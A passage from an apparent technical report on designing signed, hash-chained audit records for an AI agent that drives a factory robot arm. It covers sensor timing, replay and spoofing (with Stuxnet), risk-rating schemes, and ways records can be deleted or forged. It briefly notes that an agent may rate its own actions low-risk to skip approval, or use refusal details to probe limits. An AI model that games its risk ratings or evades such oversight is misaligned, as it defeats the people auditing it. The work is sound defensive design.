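They do this by exchanging messages with a reference clock. The device notes when it sends a request (*t*₁) and when it gets the reply (*t*₄), and the reference notes when it receives the request (*t*₂) and when it answers (*t*₃). The device's error is then

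offset = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

Suppose the device's clock is 50 ms behind the reference clock and each message takes 2 ms. The device sends a request at 0 ms by its own clock. The reference receives it at 52 ms and replies at 53 ms by the reference clock, and the reply arrives at 5 ms by the device's clock. The formula gives ((52 − 0) + (53 − 5)) / 2 = 50 ms. It assumes that both messages take equally long. If one takes 2 ms longer than the other, the result is wrong by 1 ms.

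Two protocols, NTP and PTP, use this method. NTP, which computers ordinarily use, has a median error of about 500 µs within a computing cluster, according to *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026), while the more precise PTP achieves 50 to 100 ns. Either is accurate enough for this arm, which moves about an eighth of a millimetre in 500 µs.

The larger errors usually arise between the sensor and the clock. The robot in *FoMo* (2026), a dataset for robot navigation, used PTP, but its computer timestamped the data from two motion sensors only after it arrived over USB. The delays were 56 ms and 60 ms, slightly larger than the error in the example above. To measure the delay of the robot's camera, the team filmed a stream of barcodes that each contained the current time and compared those times with the camera's timestamps. *i2Nav-Robot* (2025) had the same problem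 with a radar and a wheel sensor that could not synchronize in hardware. The team worked out the fixed delays of these two sensors afterwards and reduced the error to milliseconds, compared with microseconds for the other sensors.

NTP and PTP don't attach an error estimate to each timestamp, but a computer running PTP has a current estimate of its own offset, which the recording software can copy into the sensor reference. The robot in *Boxi* (2025) logged its offsets every second. The gap between each computer's system clock and its network clock usually stayed below 10 µs, but in rare cases one computer's reading jumped above 1 ms. A single check at the start of a shift would probably have missed those jumps. Winfield and colleagues record the robot's time and the recorder's time separately, so an investigator can see when the two differ.

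For the 14:03 move, the reference to the overhead camera might look like this:

```
"sensor_refs": [
  {
    "device": "CAM-7731",
    "calibration": {"id": "cal-2026-09-18", "hash": "sha256:<hash>"},
    "start": "2026-11-12T14:03:09.000Z",
    "end": "2026-11-12T14:03:16.500Z",
    "rate_hz": 10,
    "filter": "none",
    "clock": {
      "protocol": "PTP",
      "offset_us": 6,
      "offset_measured_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:16.000Z",
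      "image_delay_ms": 38
    },
    "bytes": 23040000,
    "stored_at": "cell4-video/000318",
    "hash": "sha256:<hash of the stored images>",
    "retain_until": "2026-11-17T14:03:00Z"
  }
]
```

### Correct hashes of false data

Data with a matching hash can still be wrong, for several reasons:

- **Drift.** A sensor slowly loses accuracy. If the force sensor reads 8 N low, a 55 N contact enters the record as 47 N, which is within the arm's limit.
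- **Occlusion.** Something blocks the view, such as a pallet in front of the scanner or the arm itself under the overhead camera.
- **Spoofing.** Somebody gives the sensor something false to measure, for instance by putting a photograph of the empty cell in front of the lens.
- **Replay.** Somebody substitutes an old, genuine recording for the live signal.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s that needs 0.95 m to stop, including a 0.2 m margin, but can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space because its view is blocked. If an out-of-date map shows the aisle as empty, the robot drives on with no error message, and a receipt for that move would contain a valid hash of the wrong map.

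Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the documented case of replay. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that separate uranium. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two attacks. The earlier one raised the gas pressure. It recorded 21 s of ordinary sensor values and repeated them in a loop, so the control room screens and any software alarms received normal readings.

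The later attack changed the speed of the rotors. According to Langner, it suspended the normal control program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stayed at their pre-attack values. Any screen that read this memory would have shown 63,000 revolutions per minute while the rotors went up to 84,600 or, in another run, down towards 120. The rotors normally turn at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would have looked right. Many accounts wrongly describe this attack as a replay too.

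If the plant had hashed and signed the values on those screens, every check would have passed. The evidence of damage came from other sources. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had their own cameras at the plant's doors, which recorded workers carrying out 900 to 1,000 broken machines, according to diplomats quoted in Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) puts the number at about 1,000, based on the agency's inspection reports. Langner adds that staff in the hall could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

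The cameras did not show why the machines had broken, and inspectors who examined them couldn't tell either. Iranian officials said they were replacing idle machines that needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but don't conclude that it was the cause, since these centrifuges often broke anyway.

The raw data can sometimes expose a replay. Real sensor noise almost never repeats exactly, so a 21 s loop in readings taken 1,000 times a second would stand out to anyone who searched for it. A summary of peak values would not reveal the loop. Frozen values are easier to catch if the sensor adds its own counter to each reading, because a counter that stops shows that the reading is old. This check is useful even where nobody expects an attack. In the mirror laboratory, the software passed on stale readings from a power supply, and the agent couldn't tell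 that the machine had failed to start its plasma.

### Independent measurements

A second sensor is useful to the extent that it has its own wiring, power, clock and storage, and that someone else controls them. More pressure sensors connected to the infected controller at Natanz would not have helped, because the malicious code controlled what the controller passed on. In the work cell, a second angle sensor on each joint guards against a worn sensor, but a fault in a controller that both report through can falsify both readings.

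A camera on a separate network is more independent. PNNL, an American national laboratory, recommends at least two cameras at the stations where enrichment plants load and unload uranium cylinders, in case one fails, loses its view or gets knocked out of position. Inspectors can then compare their own count of cylinders with the operator's. A second camera for the arm would add another device to calibrate and another 22 TB of data a year if the employer keeps everything.

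Signing data inside the sensor protects it on its way to storage. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, describe nuclear inspection cameras that sign images close to the image sensor, inside a housing that shows signs of tampering. The IAEA says its newer cameras have similar housings and three layers of cryptographic protection. This equipment is expensive. Baldwin and colleagues also point out that a signature can't reveal tampering "before the lens", such as holding a photograph of the scene in front of the camera.

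One of their remedies is to place cameras so that each has another in view. The other is to shine light into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and check that it appears in the images. In a bench test with coloured lamps and a camera about 2 m behind its front optics, a blue spot was visible even in a brightly lit room, but they had not yet automated the check. A lamp in the work cell could do this cheaply. With a precise log of its flashes, it would also measure the camera's delay, as the barcodes did. Someone other than the person in charge of the video should choose the pattern.

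The most direct check is to measure the result. Penkov and colleagues did this with X-ray mirrors, which consist of many thin layers. The agent wrote instructions for a machine to deposit 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. The thickness of a pair, called the period, determines the angles at which the mirror reflects X-rays, so a reflectivity scan of the finished mirror gives the period without relying on the machine's log. Before any deposition, the team decided that a mirror would pass if its average period was within 3% of the target.

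| Mirror | Instructions | Measured period | Difference from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Based on the laboratory's old calibration | 8.254 nm | 20.5% | Fail |
| 2 | Same as for mirror 1 | 8.191 nm | 19.6% | Fail |
| 3 | Agent's first correction | 6.695 nm | 2.26% | Pass |
| 4 | Agent's second correction | 6.796 nm | 0.79% | Pass |

The software checked the instructions for the two failed mirrors and gave no warnings, and the machine completed every step without an alarm. But carbon was building up about 30% faster than the old calibration indicated. Receipts based on the machine's reports would have recorded two successes. Another time, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine ran the whole process on an empty holder and finished normally. A simple thickness check that day revealed the mistake.

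The agent couldn't alter the measurements used to score it, because its account could write only to its own project and a person entered every result. That separation is the part most worth copying. The scoring was not fully independent, though, since the same team fitted the X-ray curves and Penkov owns the company that makes the control software. Nobody deliberately tried to break the account restrictions, either.

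Fixing the criterion beforehand also mattered. The first layers deposited in mirror 3 had a period 3.23% from the target, so anyone who could decide afterwards whether to judge the mirror by those layers or by the average could have decided whether it passed. But even a good criterion can miss defects it doesn't measure. Two of the four mirrors passed, although all four had a base layer about 13 nm thick instead of 19.7 nm.

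A scale under the target tray could do the same job for the arm. Toraman wants such an observation to be a separate signed record that names its method and time window and contains the hash of the receipt it refers to. The criterion might be that the weight on the tray rises by 1.80 to 1.90 kg within five seconds of the arm stopping. Meeting this criterion would confirm the delivery, but it wouldn't show whether the arm hit anyone on the way.

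| Check | Cost | Independence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor through the same controller | Low | Low | False data from the controller |
| Second sensor on a separate path | Moderate, mainly equipment and storage | High if another party runs it | Anything out of its view |
| Signed sensor output | High with sealed housings and managed keys | Depends on who holds the key | Drift, and tampering in front of the sensor |
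| Measurement of the result | Low for a scale, high for an X-ray scan | High if the agent and the controller can't alter it | Harm along the way, and anything outside the criterion |

For a shared cell, a scale and a camera whose footage is stored separately are probably the best value. Signed cameras make more sense where someone has a strong reason to cheat.

### Workers on camera

The overhead camera films people all day, though an investigator may never need more than a few seconds of the footage. In the EU, video in which someone can recognise a worker is personal data, so the employer needs a lawful reason to record it and should not keep it longer than that reason requires. A three-shift buffer is easier to justify than a year of footage. The employer can also point the camera at the zone and the tray rather than at people's workstations, and rely on the scanner for routine records.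 The scanner records distances, which show that somebody was in the zone but not who it was. After an accident, an investigator still needs the camera footage to see whose wrist the arm hit.

Blurring a colleague's face in a video changes the video's hash, so the redacted copy fails the check against the receipt, just as a forged copy would. The simplest solution is to keep the original encrypted and sign a record that contains both hashes, the areas blurred, the reason, and the name of the person who blurred them. A lawyer who receives the redacted copy must then trust that person or ask a court to let an expert compare the two versions.

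Hashing parts of each image separately, like the fields of a state record, avoids this. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) describes sensors that compute and sign such hashes themselves. An uncompressed greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 307,200 bytes and divides into 48 square tiles. A salted hash for each tile adds 1,536 bytes, or 0.5%. The employer can then withhold the tiles that show the colleague's face and supply only their hashes. This doesn't work with ordinary video compression, which stores most images as changes from earlier ones, so the camera would have to save each tile separately.

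An employer might also withhold the tiles that show the gripper and cite privacy as the reason. The lawyer would see which tiles were missing and could ask a court to order their release, but the employer could only release them if the original footage still existed. Therefore, as soon as anyone reports an injury, the employer should extend the retention date for the original footage until the claim is over.

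## Recording the risk of the action

Identical tool calls can produce a move to an empty tray or a move past somebody's hand, but the second needs more checking. Before the action, the software can use a risk field in the receipt to decide how much checking to do, for instance whether to ask a person for approval. After an accident, the field shows an investigator what danger the employer's system had predicted.

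Formats often merge four quantities that the receipt should keep apart:

- **Severity** is how bad the harm could be.
- **Likelihood** is how probable that harm is.
- **Irreversibility** is how hard it would be to undo the effect.
- **Confidence** is how sure the model is that it chose the right action.

Cutting a steel sheet is irreversible but harms nobody if the work cell is empty. A robot arm that breaks someone's wrist can return to its starting position, but that doesn't undo the injury. A model's 95% confidence that it picked the correct tray doesn't indicate whether anyone is standing next to the tray.

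### What a single score hides

Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, describe software that decides whether AI agents may change a mobile phone network, for example by putting a radio cell to sleep. Its risk score is

0.3 × (risk class) + 0.3 × (age of the data) + 0.2 × (conflict with other requests) + 0.2 × (load on the equipment)

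In the score, the risk class counts as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the other terms run from 0 to 1. An energy-saving action that scores 0.30 or less can go ahead without further evidence. A high-risk action with fresh data, no conflicts and idle equipment scores 0.24 and passes. A low-risk action whose data has reached the age limit scores 0.36 and has to wait. If the receipts recorded only these scores, the high-risk action would look safer. Liu and colleagues add a second check that can stop such an action. They fit this check separately for each risk class, but they set the weights in the score by hand.

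*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares a weighted sum with a rule that refuses an action if any check fails. With weights and a threshold from a vendor's published example, the sum allowed 56 of 63 constructed coding actions that the software should have blocked. A sum tuned with hindsight allowed none of them. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the two methods always agree only if every warning has enough weight to reach the refusal threshold by itself. A sum that meets this condition is safe, but the receipt may as well list the warnings.

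### Four schemes and one move

HDP-P, the proposal from Helixar Labs, classifies actions by irreversibility:

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor, holding a position | Ordinary delegation token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Moving a part, opening a door | Token for physical actions; software logs the action |
| 2 | Not practically reversible | Cutting material, dispensing fluid | As for Class 1, and a person confirms beforehand |
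| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | Surgical incision, high-force contact with tissue | Prohibited unless the token explicitly allows it and two people confirm |

Irreversibility is a poor guide to how much attention an action deserves. If every irreversible action needed confirmation and all 400 of the cell's moves per shift were cuts, somebody would have to confirm one every 72 seconds and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

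The software has to choose the class from the real surroundings, not from a simulation. Moving a part is normally a Class 1 action, but it becomes Class 2 in one of Helixar Labs' scenarios, where an arm heads for an occupied bay at high speed. If the arm could press hard on somebody, Class 3 would fit better. The sample token sets a ceiling of Class 1 but also requires confirmation for Class 2, so it is unclear whether the software should refuse a Class 2 move or ask for confirmation.

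RCAN, an open protocol for robots, relies on the model's confidence instead. The RCAN Working Group's *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (2026) argues that the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots omits which model produced a command and how confident it was. RCAN's *AI Accountability* chapter lets the owner set a minimum confidence for each type of command. The sample settings in RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* are 0.90 for handling objects, 0.85 for navigation, 0.70 for streaming video and 0.50 for an emergency stop. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* page uses 0.75 for control commands, so these numbers are local choices and the receipt has to include the threshold as well as the confidence. An emergency stop arguably shouldn't have a threshold, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm.

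When confidence is too low, the owner's settings determine whether the software blocks the command, passes it to a higher-level model or lets it through with a "bypassed" mark. According to RCAN's safety page, a low-confidence command to handle an object can never get through, but the last option allows it. One rule worth copying is that if the model gives no confidence value, the software must leave the field out, not enter 1.0, and must treat the missing value as low.

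The confidence can come from the model or from the software around it, and RCAN's record has no field to show which. It also doesn't have to be calibrated, so 0.90 may not mean being right nine times in ten. If it were calibrated, a cell that made 400 moves per shift at exactly 0.90 would get about 40 wrong, so either the threshold is too low for a factory or the number isn't a probability. Under Zabolotnii's sensible rule, low confidence may lead to more checking, but high confidence must never remove a check.

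The Model Context Protocol lets the maker of a tool attach four hints to it, which state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it interacts with the outside world. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification requires client software, which connects the model to its tools, to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, a server could label a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files.

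The hints would be of limited use in the work cell even if the employer ran both the client and the server and had good reason to trust them. They describe the tool and not the individual call, so `move_part` has the same hints whether the zone is empty or occupied. The "destructive" hint also fits files better than robot arms. The hint about repetition is the most useful for the arm, because repeating a relative move takes the part too far.

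ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), known as ISO 12100, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, so a receipt needs a separate field for other damage, such as a spoiled batch or a polluted river. A revision is under way, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) page lists a draft from July 2026.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), an unchanged reproduction of ISO's guidance on applying the standard, splits the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding harm. In one of its sample methods, a worker may be able to avoid harm from parts moving at less than 0.25 m/s if the worker knows the risk and can notice it and react. If a technician raised the arm's speed limit to 0.35 m/s, the designer could no longer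 rely on the speed condition, and the risk estimate would need revising too.

Another sample method is a table of severity against probability. A broken wrist could count as "serious" (the worker can return to work at some point) or "moderate" (the worker can return to the same job). The guidance allows for different teams reaching different results. The table below uses "serious" and assumes a model confidence of 0.93 in both cases.

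| Scheme | 14:03 move, zone clear | Same move, worker in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| HDP-P | Class 1, goes ahead | Class 2 or 3, one or two people must confirm |
| RCAN, sample confidence threshold | Passes | Passes |
| RCAN, sample approval rule | A person must approve | A person must approve |
| Model Context Protocol | Not read-only, not safe to repeat | The same |
| ISO guidance, sample table | Serious and remote: low | Serious and likely: high |

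Only HDP-P and the ISO table distinguish the two cases, and they do so only if somebody supplies the state of the zone.

The receipt should also specify whether its likelihood applies to a move, a shift or a year. The cell makes 100,000 moves a year. If the chance of an injury is 1 in 100,000 per move, "remote" fairly describes the risk of one move, but the chance of at least one injury in a year is about 63%.

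### Why the call is not enough

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much risk a checker misses if it sees only the action. It contains 100 pairs of office tasks for AI agents. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but one breaks company policy because of what happened earlier. In one pair, the agent publishes a sale announcement, and the only difference is whether the required approval exists.

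An AI auditor that saw only the final action, including its arguments, caught 9% of the violations. When it also had the earlier steps and the surrounding records, and used them to reconstruct the state of the task, it caught 96%. Four other models caught 7% to 13% with the action alone and 88% to 97% with the reconstructed state. The auditors still accepted 82% to 94% of the harmless twins, so the high catch rates did not come from refusing everything. Access to the history was not enough without reconstructing the state, since a rule-based guard that read the earlier steps but didn't work out the state left 92% of the violations in place.

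Cong and colleagues wrote the tasks to make the final action look harmless, which partly explains the 9%. They tested office and online-shopping work, so the percentages don't transfer to a robot arm. The reason for the gap still applies, because the `move_part` arguments are the same whether or not a worker is in the zone.

In a factory, a scanner can measure much of the relevant state, and a simple rule can turn the reading into a class. An AI auditor would be slower. When Cong and colleagues audited a company's marketing agent, each check took a median of 430 ms, and one in twenty took 1.9 s or more. If the employer uses an AI auditor, the software has to read the zone again after the check, because somebody may have walked in.

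### Recording more when the risk is higher

Software designed by Liu and colleagues keeps a minimal record of every final decision. It adds a full record when it needs further evidence before allowing an action, or when it allows one under relaxed rules because it can't fetch that evidence. The full record identifies the readings used, the versions of the model, tools and policy, and the stored evidence. The software writes this record after the decision, so recording doesn't delay the action. The team tested the design on simulated and emulated radio networks.

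For the arm, this approach would leave the least detailed record where an investigator may need it most. People get hurt during routine moves, and the 14:03 move was routine. Every class should therefore have the same intent, dispatch and outcome records, state hashes, and joint and scanner data. A higher class can add a signed approval for the exact move, a saved video clip and a timestamp from an outside authority. Any event that freezes the camera's buffer should save a clip, whatever the class.

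Liu and colleagues also require a refusal receipt to give the reason, the checks that failed, a hash of the state and whether the agent may try again. After two retries in a row that fix nothing, the matter goes to a person. The receipt can also give the range of values that would pass. For the refused 2 s move, if the arm needs 1 s to speed up and 1 s to slow down, the shortest acceptable time is 0.6 / 0.25 + 1 = 3.4 s. An investigator with that figure could tell that the later request for 4 s was a reasonable correction. The drawback of giving the range is that a misbehaving agent would learn exactly how close to the limit it can go.

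### The case for and against risk scores

A risk rating written before the move is evidence that the employer considered the danger. A year of ratings also shows whether the employer acted on them, because anyone can count the Class 2 moves that ran without approval.

Whoever rates an action's risk often benefits from a low rating. An agent that rates its own actions low-risk avoids waiting for approval, and an employer that does so avoids stopping production. Liu and colleagues recalculate the agent's declared score and require further evidence for the action if the two scores differ by more than 0.15. This doesn't restrain the employer, who controls the formula, and the design assumes that nobody acts maliciously.

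Ratings can also be badly calibrated, and receipts can't establish whether the ratings for rare injuries are accurate. After 100,000 moves without an injury, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which would not confirm a claimed rate of one in a million. Dropped parts are common enough to check, but small samples still leave doubt. Liu and colleagues had estimated that at most 13% of one group of actions would be unsafe, and 16 of 100 test cases were, a difference that chance could explain.

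Employers may object that a rating of "high" next to "allowed" shows they knew of the danger, which can count against them in a claim. Leaving out the rating would not help much, because the pre-state would still show that the zone was occupied. It is better to record the separate ratings and leave out the combined score, which an investigator could calculate from them.

### Making a rating checkable

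Zabolotnii's evidence record includes the version of the rule, a hash of the input, the result of each check, the reviewer and the reason for the decision. For the arm, a similar block could go in the intent record:

```
"risk": {
  "severity": "serious",
  "likelihood": "remote",
  "likelihood_per": "move",
  "irreversibility": "HDP-P class 1",
  "class_declared_by_agent": "1",
  "confidence": {"value": "0.93", "source": "model", "threshold": "0.90"},
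  "set_by": "cell4-risk-check 2.0.1",
  "rule": "cell4-risk-v5",
  "rule_hash": "sha256:<hash of the rule>",
  "input_state": "sha256:<root of the pre-state>",
  "design_assessment": "RA-cell4-07",
  "set_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.230Z"
}
```

An investigator who has the rule and the pre-state can run the rule again. If the result differs, either the software departed from the rule or the record is wrong. If the result is the same, the software followed the rule, but the rule may be poor. When another AI model wrote new test cases without seeing Zabolotnii's checks, the strict rule allowed 16 of the 62 faults that its checks were supposed to catch. Likewise, if the arm's rule ignores the load, it will rate a 10 kg part the same as a 1 kg part, and running the rule again won't reveal the error.

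People will sometimes need to overrule the software's risk rating, for example when the scanner mistakes a trolley for a person. The receipt should then keep both ratings, the reason for the change, and the signature of whoever made it.

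## Making changes and missing receipts detectable

The records of the 14:03 move now contain the command, the permission, the machine's state, the sensor references and the risk rating. They are ordinary text on the employer's disk, so anyone who can open the file can edit them. Hashes and signatures make most edits detectable, but they help much less when somebody withholds receipts, and hardly at all when the holder of the signing key is dishonest.

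### The complete receipt

The receipt consists of the intent, dispatch and outcome records. The example shortens the hashes and leaves out the references to the joint and scanner data, which have the same fields as the reference to the camera data.

```
{
  "record": "intent",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "agent": {"id": "cell4-planner", "version": "2.1.0",
    "model": "vendor-model-2026-10-01", "instructions_hash": "sha256:5be0..."},
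  "request": {"tool": "move_part", "tool_version": "1.4.2",
    "arguments": {"distance_m": "0.6", "duration_s": "4"}},
  "command": {"target_mm": [900, 200, 150], "duration_ms": 4000},
  "machine": {"serial": "ARM-20417", "cell": "cell-4"},
  "authority": {"decision": "allowed", "decided_by": "policy",
    "rule": "routine-moves-v3", "rule_hash": "sha256:91c7...",
    "delegated_by": "shift-leader-07", "delegation_hash": "sha256:e40a...",
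    "human_approval": "none"},
  "permission": {"id": "perm-88213", "command_hash": "sha256:07fd...",
    "max_uses": 1, "expires": "2026-11-12T14:03:13.000Z"},
  "envelope": {"id": "cell4-shared-space", "version": 12,
    "hash": "sha256:c3d8...", "read_from": "controller",
    "read_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.215Z"},
  "latest_intervention": "cell4-log-0092",
  "risk": {"severity": "serious", "likelihood": "remote",
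    "likelihood_per": "move", "irreversibility": "HDP-P class 1",
    "class_declared_by_agent": "1",
    "confidence": {"value": "0.93", "source": "model", "threshold": "0.90"},
    "set_by": "cell4-risk-check 2.0.1", "rule": "cell4-risk-v5",
    "rule_hash": "sha256:a61b...", "input_state": "sha256:2d90...",
    "design_assessment": "RA-cell4-07",
    "set_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.230Z"},
  "earlier_refusal": "cell4-000317",
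  "decided_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.240Z",
  "chain": {"id": "cell4", "seq": 949,
    "prev_hash": "sha256:6a1f...", "hash": "sha256:b82c..."},
  "sig": {"alg": "ed25519", "key_id": "cell4-recorder-01", "value": "<signature>"}
}
{
  "record": "dispatch",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "permission_uses": 1,
  "state_schema": "cell4-state-v3",
  "pre_state": {"root": "sha256:2d90...",
    "oldest_reading_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.180Z", "age_at_dispatch_ms": 82},
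  "dispatched_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.262Z",
  "chain": {"id": "cell4", "seq": 950,
    "prev_hash": "sha256:b82c...", "hash": "sha256:71e4..."},
  "sig": {"alg": "ed25519", "key_id": "cell4-recorder-01", "value": "<signature>"}
}
{
  "record": "outcome",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "reported_by": "controller",
  "reported_outcome": "succeeded",
  "reported_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:15.301Z",
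  "controller_count": 41208,
  "state_schema": "cell4-state-v3",
  "post_states": [
    {"taken": "on_report", "root": "sha256:8c35...",
      "read_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:15.310Z"},
    {"taken": "settled", "root": "sha256:d7f2...",
      "read_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:16.420Z"}],
  "sensor_refs": [
    {"device": "CAM-7731",
      "calibration": {"id": "cal-2026-09-18", "hash": "sha256:19ae..."},
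      "start": "2026-11-12T14:03:09.000Z", "end": "2026-11-12T14:03:16.500Z",
      "rate_hz": 10, "filter": "none",
      "clock": {"protocol": "PTP", "offset_us": 6,
        "offset_measured_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:16.000Z", "image_delay_ms": 38},
      "bytes": 23040000, "stored_at": "cell4-video/000318",
      "hash": "sha256:50cc...", "retain_until": "2026-11-17T14:03:00Z"}],
  "chain": {"id": "cell4", "seq": 951,
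    "prev_hash": "sha256:71e4...", "hash": "sha256:f3a9..."},
  "sig": {"alg": "ed25519", "key_id": "cell4-recorder-01", "value": "<signature>"}
}
```

The `chain` and `sig` blocks seal each record. The software adds them as it writes the record. If it waited for the outcome, somebody could rewrite the intent record after seeing how the move ended.

### Sealing a record

For the intent record, the software takes these steps:

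1. It gives the record the next number in the chain, 949, and copies in the hash of record 948, which is the refusal of the 2 s request.
2. It sets aside the record's own `hash` and the signature's `value`, which don't exist yet, and puts everything else into the same canonical form as the state records.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes and stores it as `hash`.
4. It puts a fixed label such as `cell4-receipt-v1:` in front of the hash and signs the two together with Ed25519, a common signature method. The label stops anyone from passing off the signature as one on a different kind of document.
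5. It saves the record to disk. The dispatch record will then copy `b82c...` as its own `prev_hash`.

This is essentially Toraman's method. The signature doesn't cover the stored `hash` field, so someone could overwrite that field without invalidating the signature. A verifier therefore has to recompute the hash from the record.

Sharif's recipe differs slightly in that each record contains the hash of the whole previous record, including its signature. Both recipes work, but a verifier that uses the wrong one will find every link broken, so the issuer has to publish which one it used.

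### What a verifier finds in three receipts

Receipt 317 records the refused request, 318 records the 14:03 move, and 319 records the move after it. In the listing, each receipt is a single link, so the hash shown for 318 is the hash of its outcome record.

```
317   refused, 2 s    previous 44d1...   hash 6a1f...
318   moved, 4 s      previous 6a1f...   hash f3a9...
319   next move       previous f3a9...   hash 0e57...
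```

Suppose somebody at the factory can edit the file but doesn't have the signing key.

| Change to the file | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Alters the speed limits recorded in 318 | The recomputed hash differs from the stored one, and the signature fails |
| Alters 318 and updates its hash to match | The signature fails, and 319 still contains the old hash |
| Deletes 318 | A number is missing, and the hash in 319 doesn't match 317 |
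| Deletes 318 and renumbers 319 | The signature on 319 fails |
| Swaps 318 and 319 | The links don't match in that order, but sorting by number repairs the file |
| Swaps them and exchanges their numbers | Both signatures fail |
| Inserts an invented approval after 317 | The approval has no valid signature, and 318 doesn't link to it |
| Deletes 319 | Nothing |

Deleting the oldest receipts is also detectable, at least in Toraman's format, because the verifier must reject a chain that doesn't start with its first receipt. In July 2026, an independent program checked 23 files containing attacks on this format and found a problem in all of them. One file contained receipts spliced together from two genuine chains, each of which passed when checked alone.

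Appended receipts are harder to detect. Someone with the key for the neighbouring cell could add a receipt 320 to this chain. The change of key reveals the addition if the receipt names the same agent, but a receipt that names a new agent passes all of Toraman's checks. A verifier therefore also needs a list of the agents and keys that belong in each chain.

Lawful deletion creates another way to tamper with records. Sharif's format lets an employer replace a record with a deletion notice, for example after a privacy request. The notice includes the original record's hash so that verifiers can accept the broken link. But it keeps the old signature, which no longer matches the content, so a verifier who accepts such notices can't tell who erased the record. The issuer should sign the notice with a new signature.

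### Receipts missing from the end

The last row of the table is the most serious case. If the employer deletes receipts 318 and 319, the chain ends with the refusal, so it looks as if the software refused a fast move and the arm then stood still. Wilder points out that nothing in the file can reveal the deletion, because an honest copy made before those receipts were written would be identical.

A checkpoint, a short signed statement of the chain's latest record number and hash, can help reveal missing receipts. In Toraman's format, it also includes the chain's name and the time. If the insurer received a checkpoint for record 951 and the employer later hands over a chain that ends at 948, the two conflict. The employer would need to explain the conflict, but it doesn't prove deletion, since the issuer might have signed two different histories or made a mistake.

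Someone other than the employer has to keep the checkpoints, because the employer won't volunteer one that incriminates it. A checkpoint also protects only the receipts made before it. At 400 moves per shift, hourly checkpoints leave up to 50 moves unprotected, and a checkpoint sent at 14:00 would not protect the 14:03 move. So the recorder should send one immediately after a protective stop or a press of the cell's event button. It should also keep sending them while the arm is idle, so that a missing checkpoint indicates a fault or that someone has pulled out the cable.

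A verifier must also ignore a checkpoint whose signature it can't confirm. Otherwise anyone could write a false checkpoint and accuse the employer of destroying evidence. Toraman reports that every verifier released so far for the format instead counts such a checkpoint against the chain.

Sharif instead proposes a closing record with the number of records in the session and a combined hash. A missing closing record should raise suspicion, but a session that crashed won't have one either, so the employer can blame a crash.

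Every new chain adds another end from which receipts can disappear. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a log of tool calls whose chain starts again at each reboot. Somebody could hide the deletion of the last hour's records by restarting the computer. The first record after a restart should therefore contain the last hash of the previous chain. So should the first record after a change of signing key, which also requires a new chain in Toraman's format.

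### Two histories, or a new one

Everything so far assumes that the person tampering doesn't have the key. An employer who has it can sign two versions of receipt 318, one for the insurer that shows a clear zone and one for the lawyer that names an approver. The employer can also rewrite the whole chain after the accident. An ordinary computer could re-sign a year's 300,000 records in minutes, and every link and signature would be correct.

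Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked on part of this problem in the late 1990s. In their design, a computer replaces its secret key after each log entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who breaks in at 15:00 can't forge the entries from 14:03. The design doesn't stop someone who kept the first key from forging entries, because all the later keys can be computed from it.

The useful evidence against the employer is whatever other people received before the rewrite. If the insurer and the lawyer each have a signed record 951 and the hashes differ, the two signatures prove that the holder of the key signed two histories. But the insurer and the lawyer have to compare their records to discover this, and they have little reason to do so before a lawsuit.

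### Registering with an outside log

A transparency log is a single record that everyone can inspect. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to arrange a log as a tree of hashes, so its operator can give short proofs that an entry is in the log and that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Certificate transparency applies this idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a website's owner can discover one issued without permission.

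SCITT extends the approach to signed statements of any kind. Its specification, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), became an RFC on the IETF's standards track in June 2026, so it has a firmer status than the receipt drafts. The issuer submits a signed statement. The log's operator checks the signature and whether the statement meets the log's published rules, adds the statement to the log, and returns a signed proof of registration. The specification calls this proof a "receipt", which could be confused with an action receipt.

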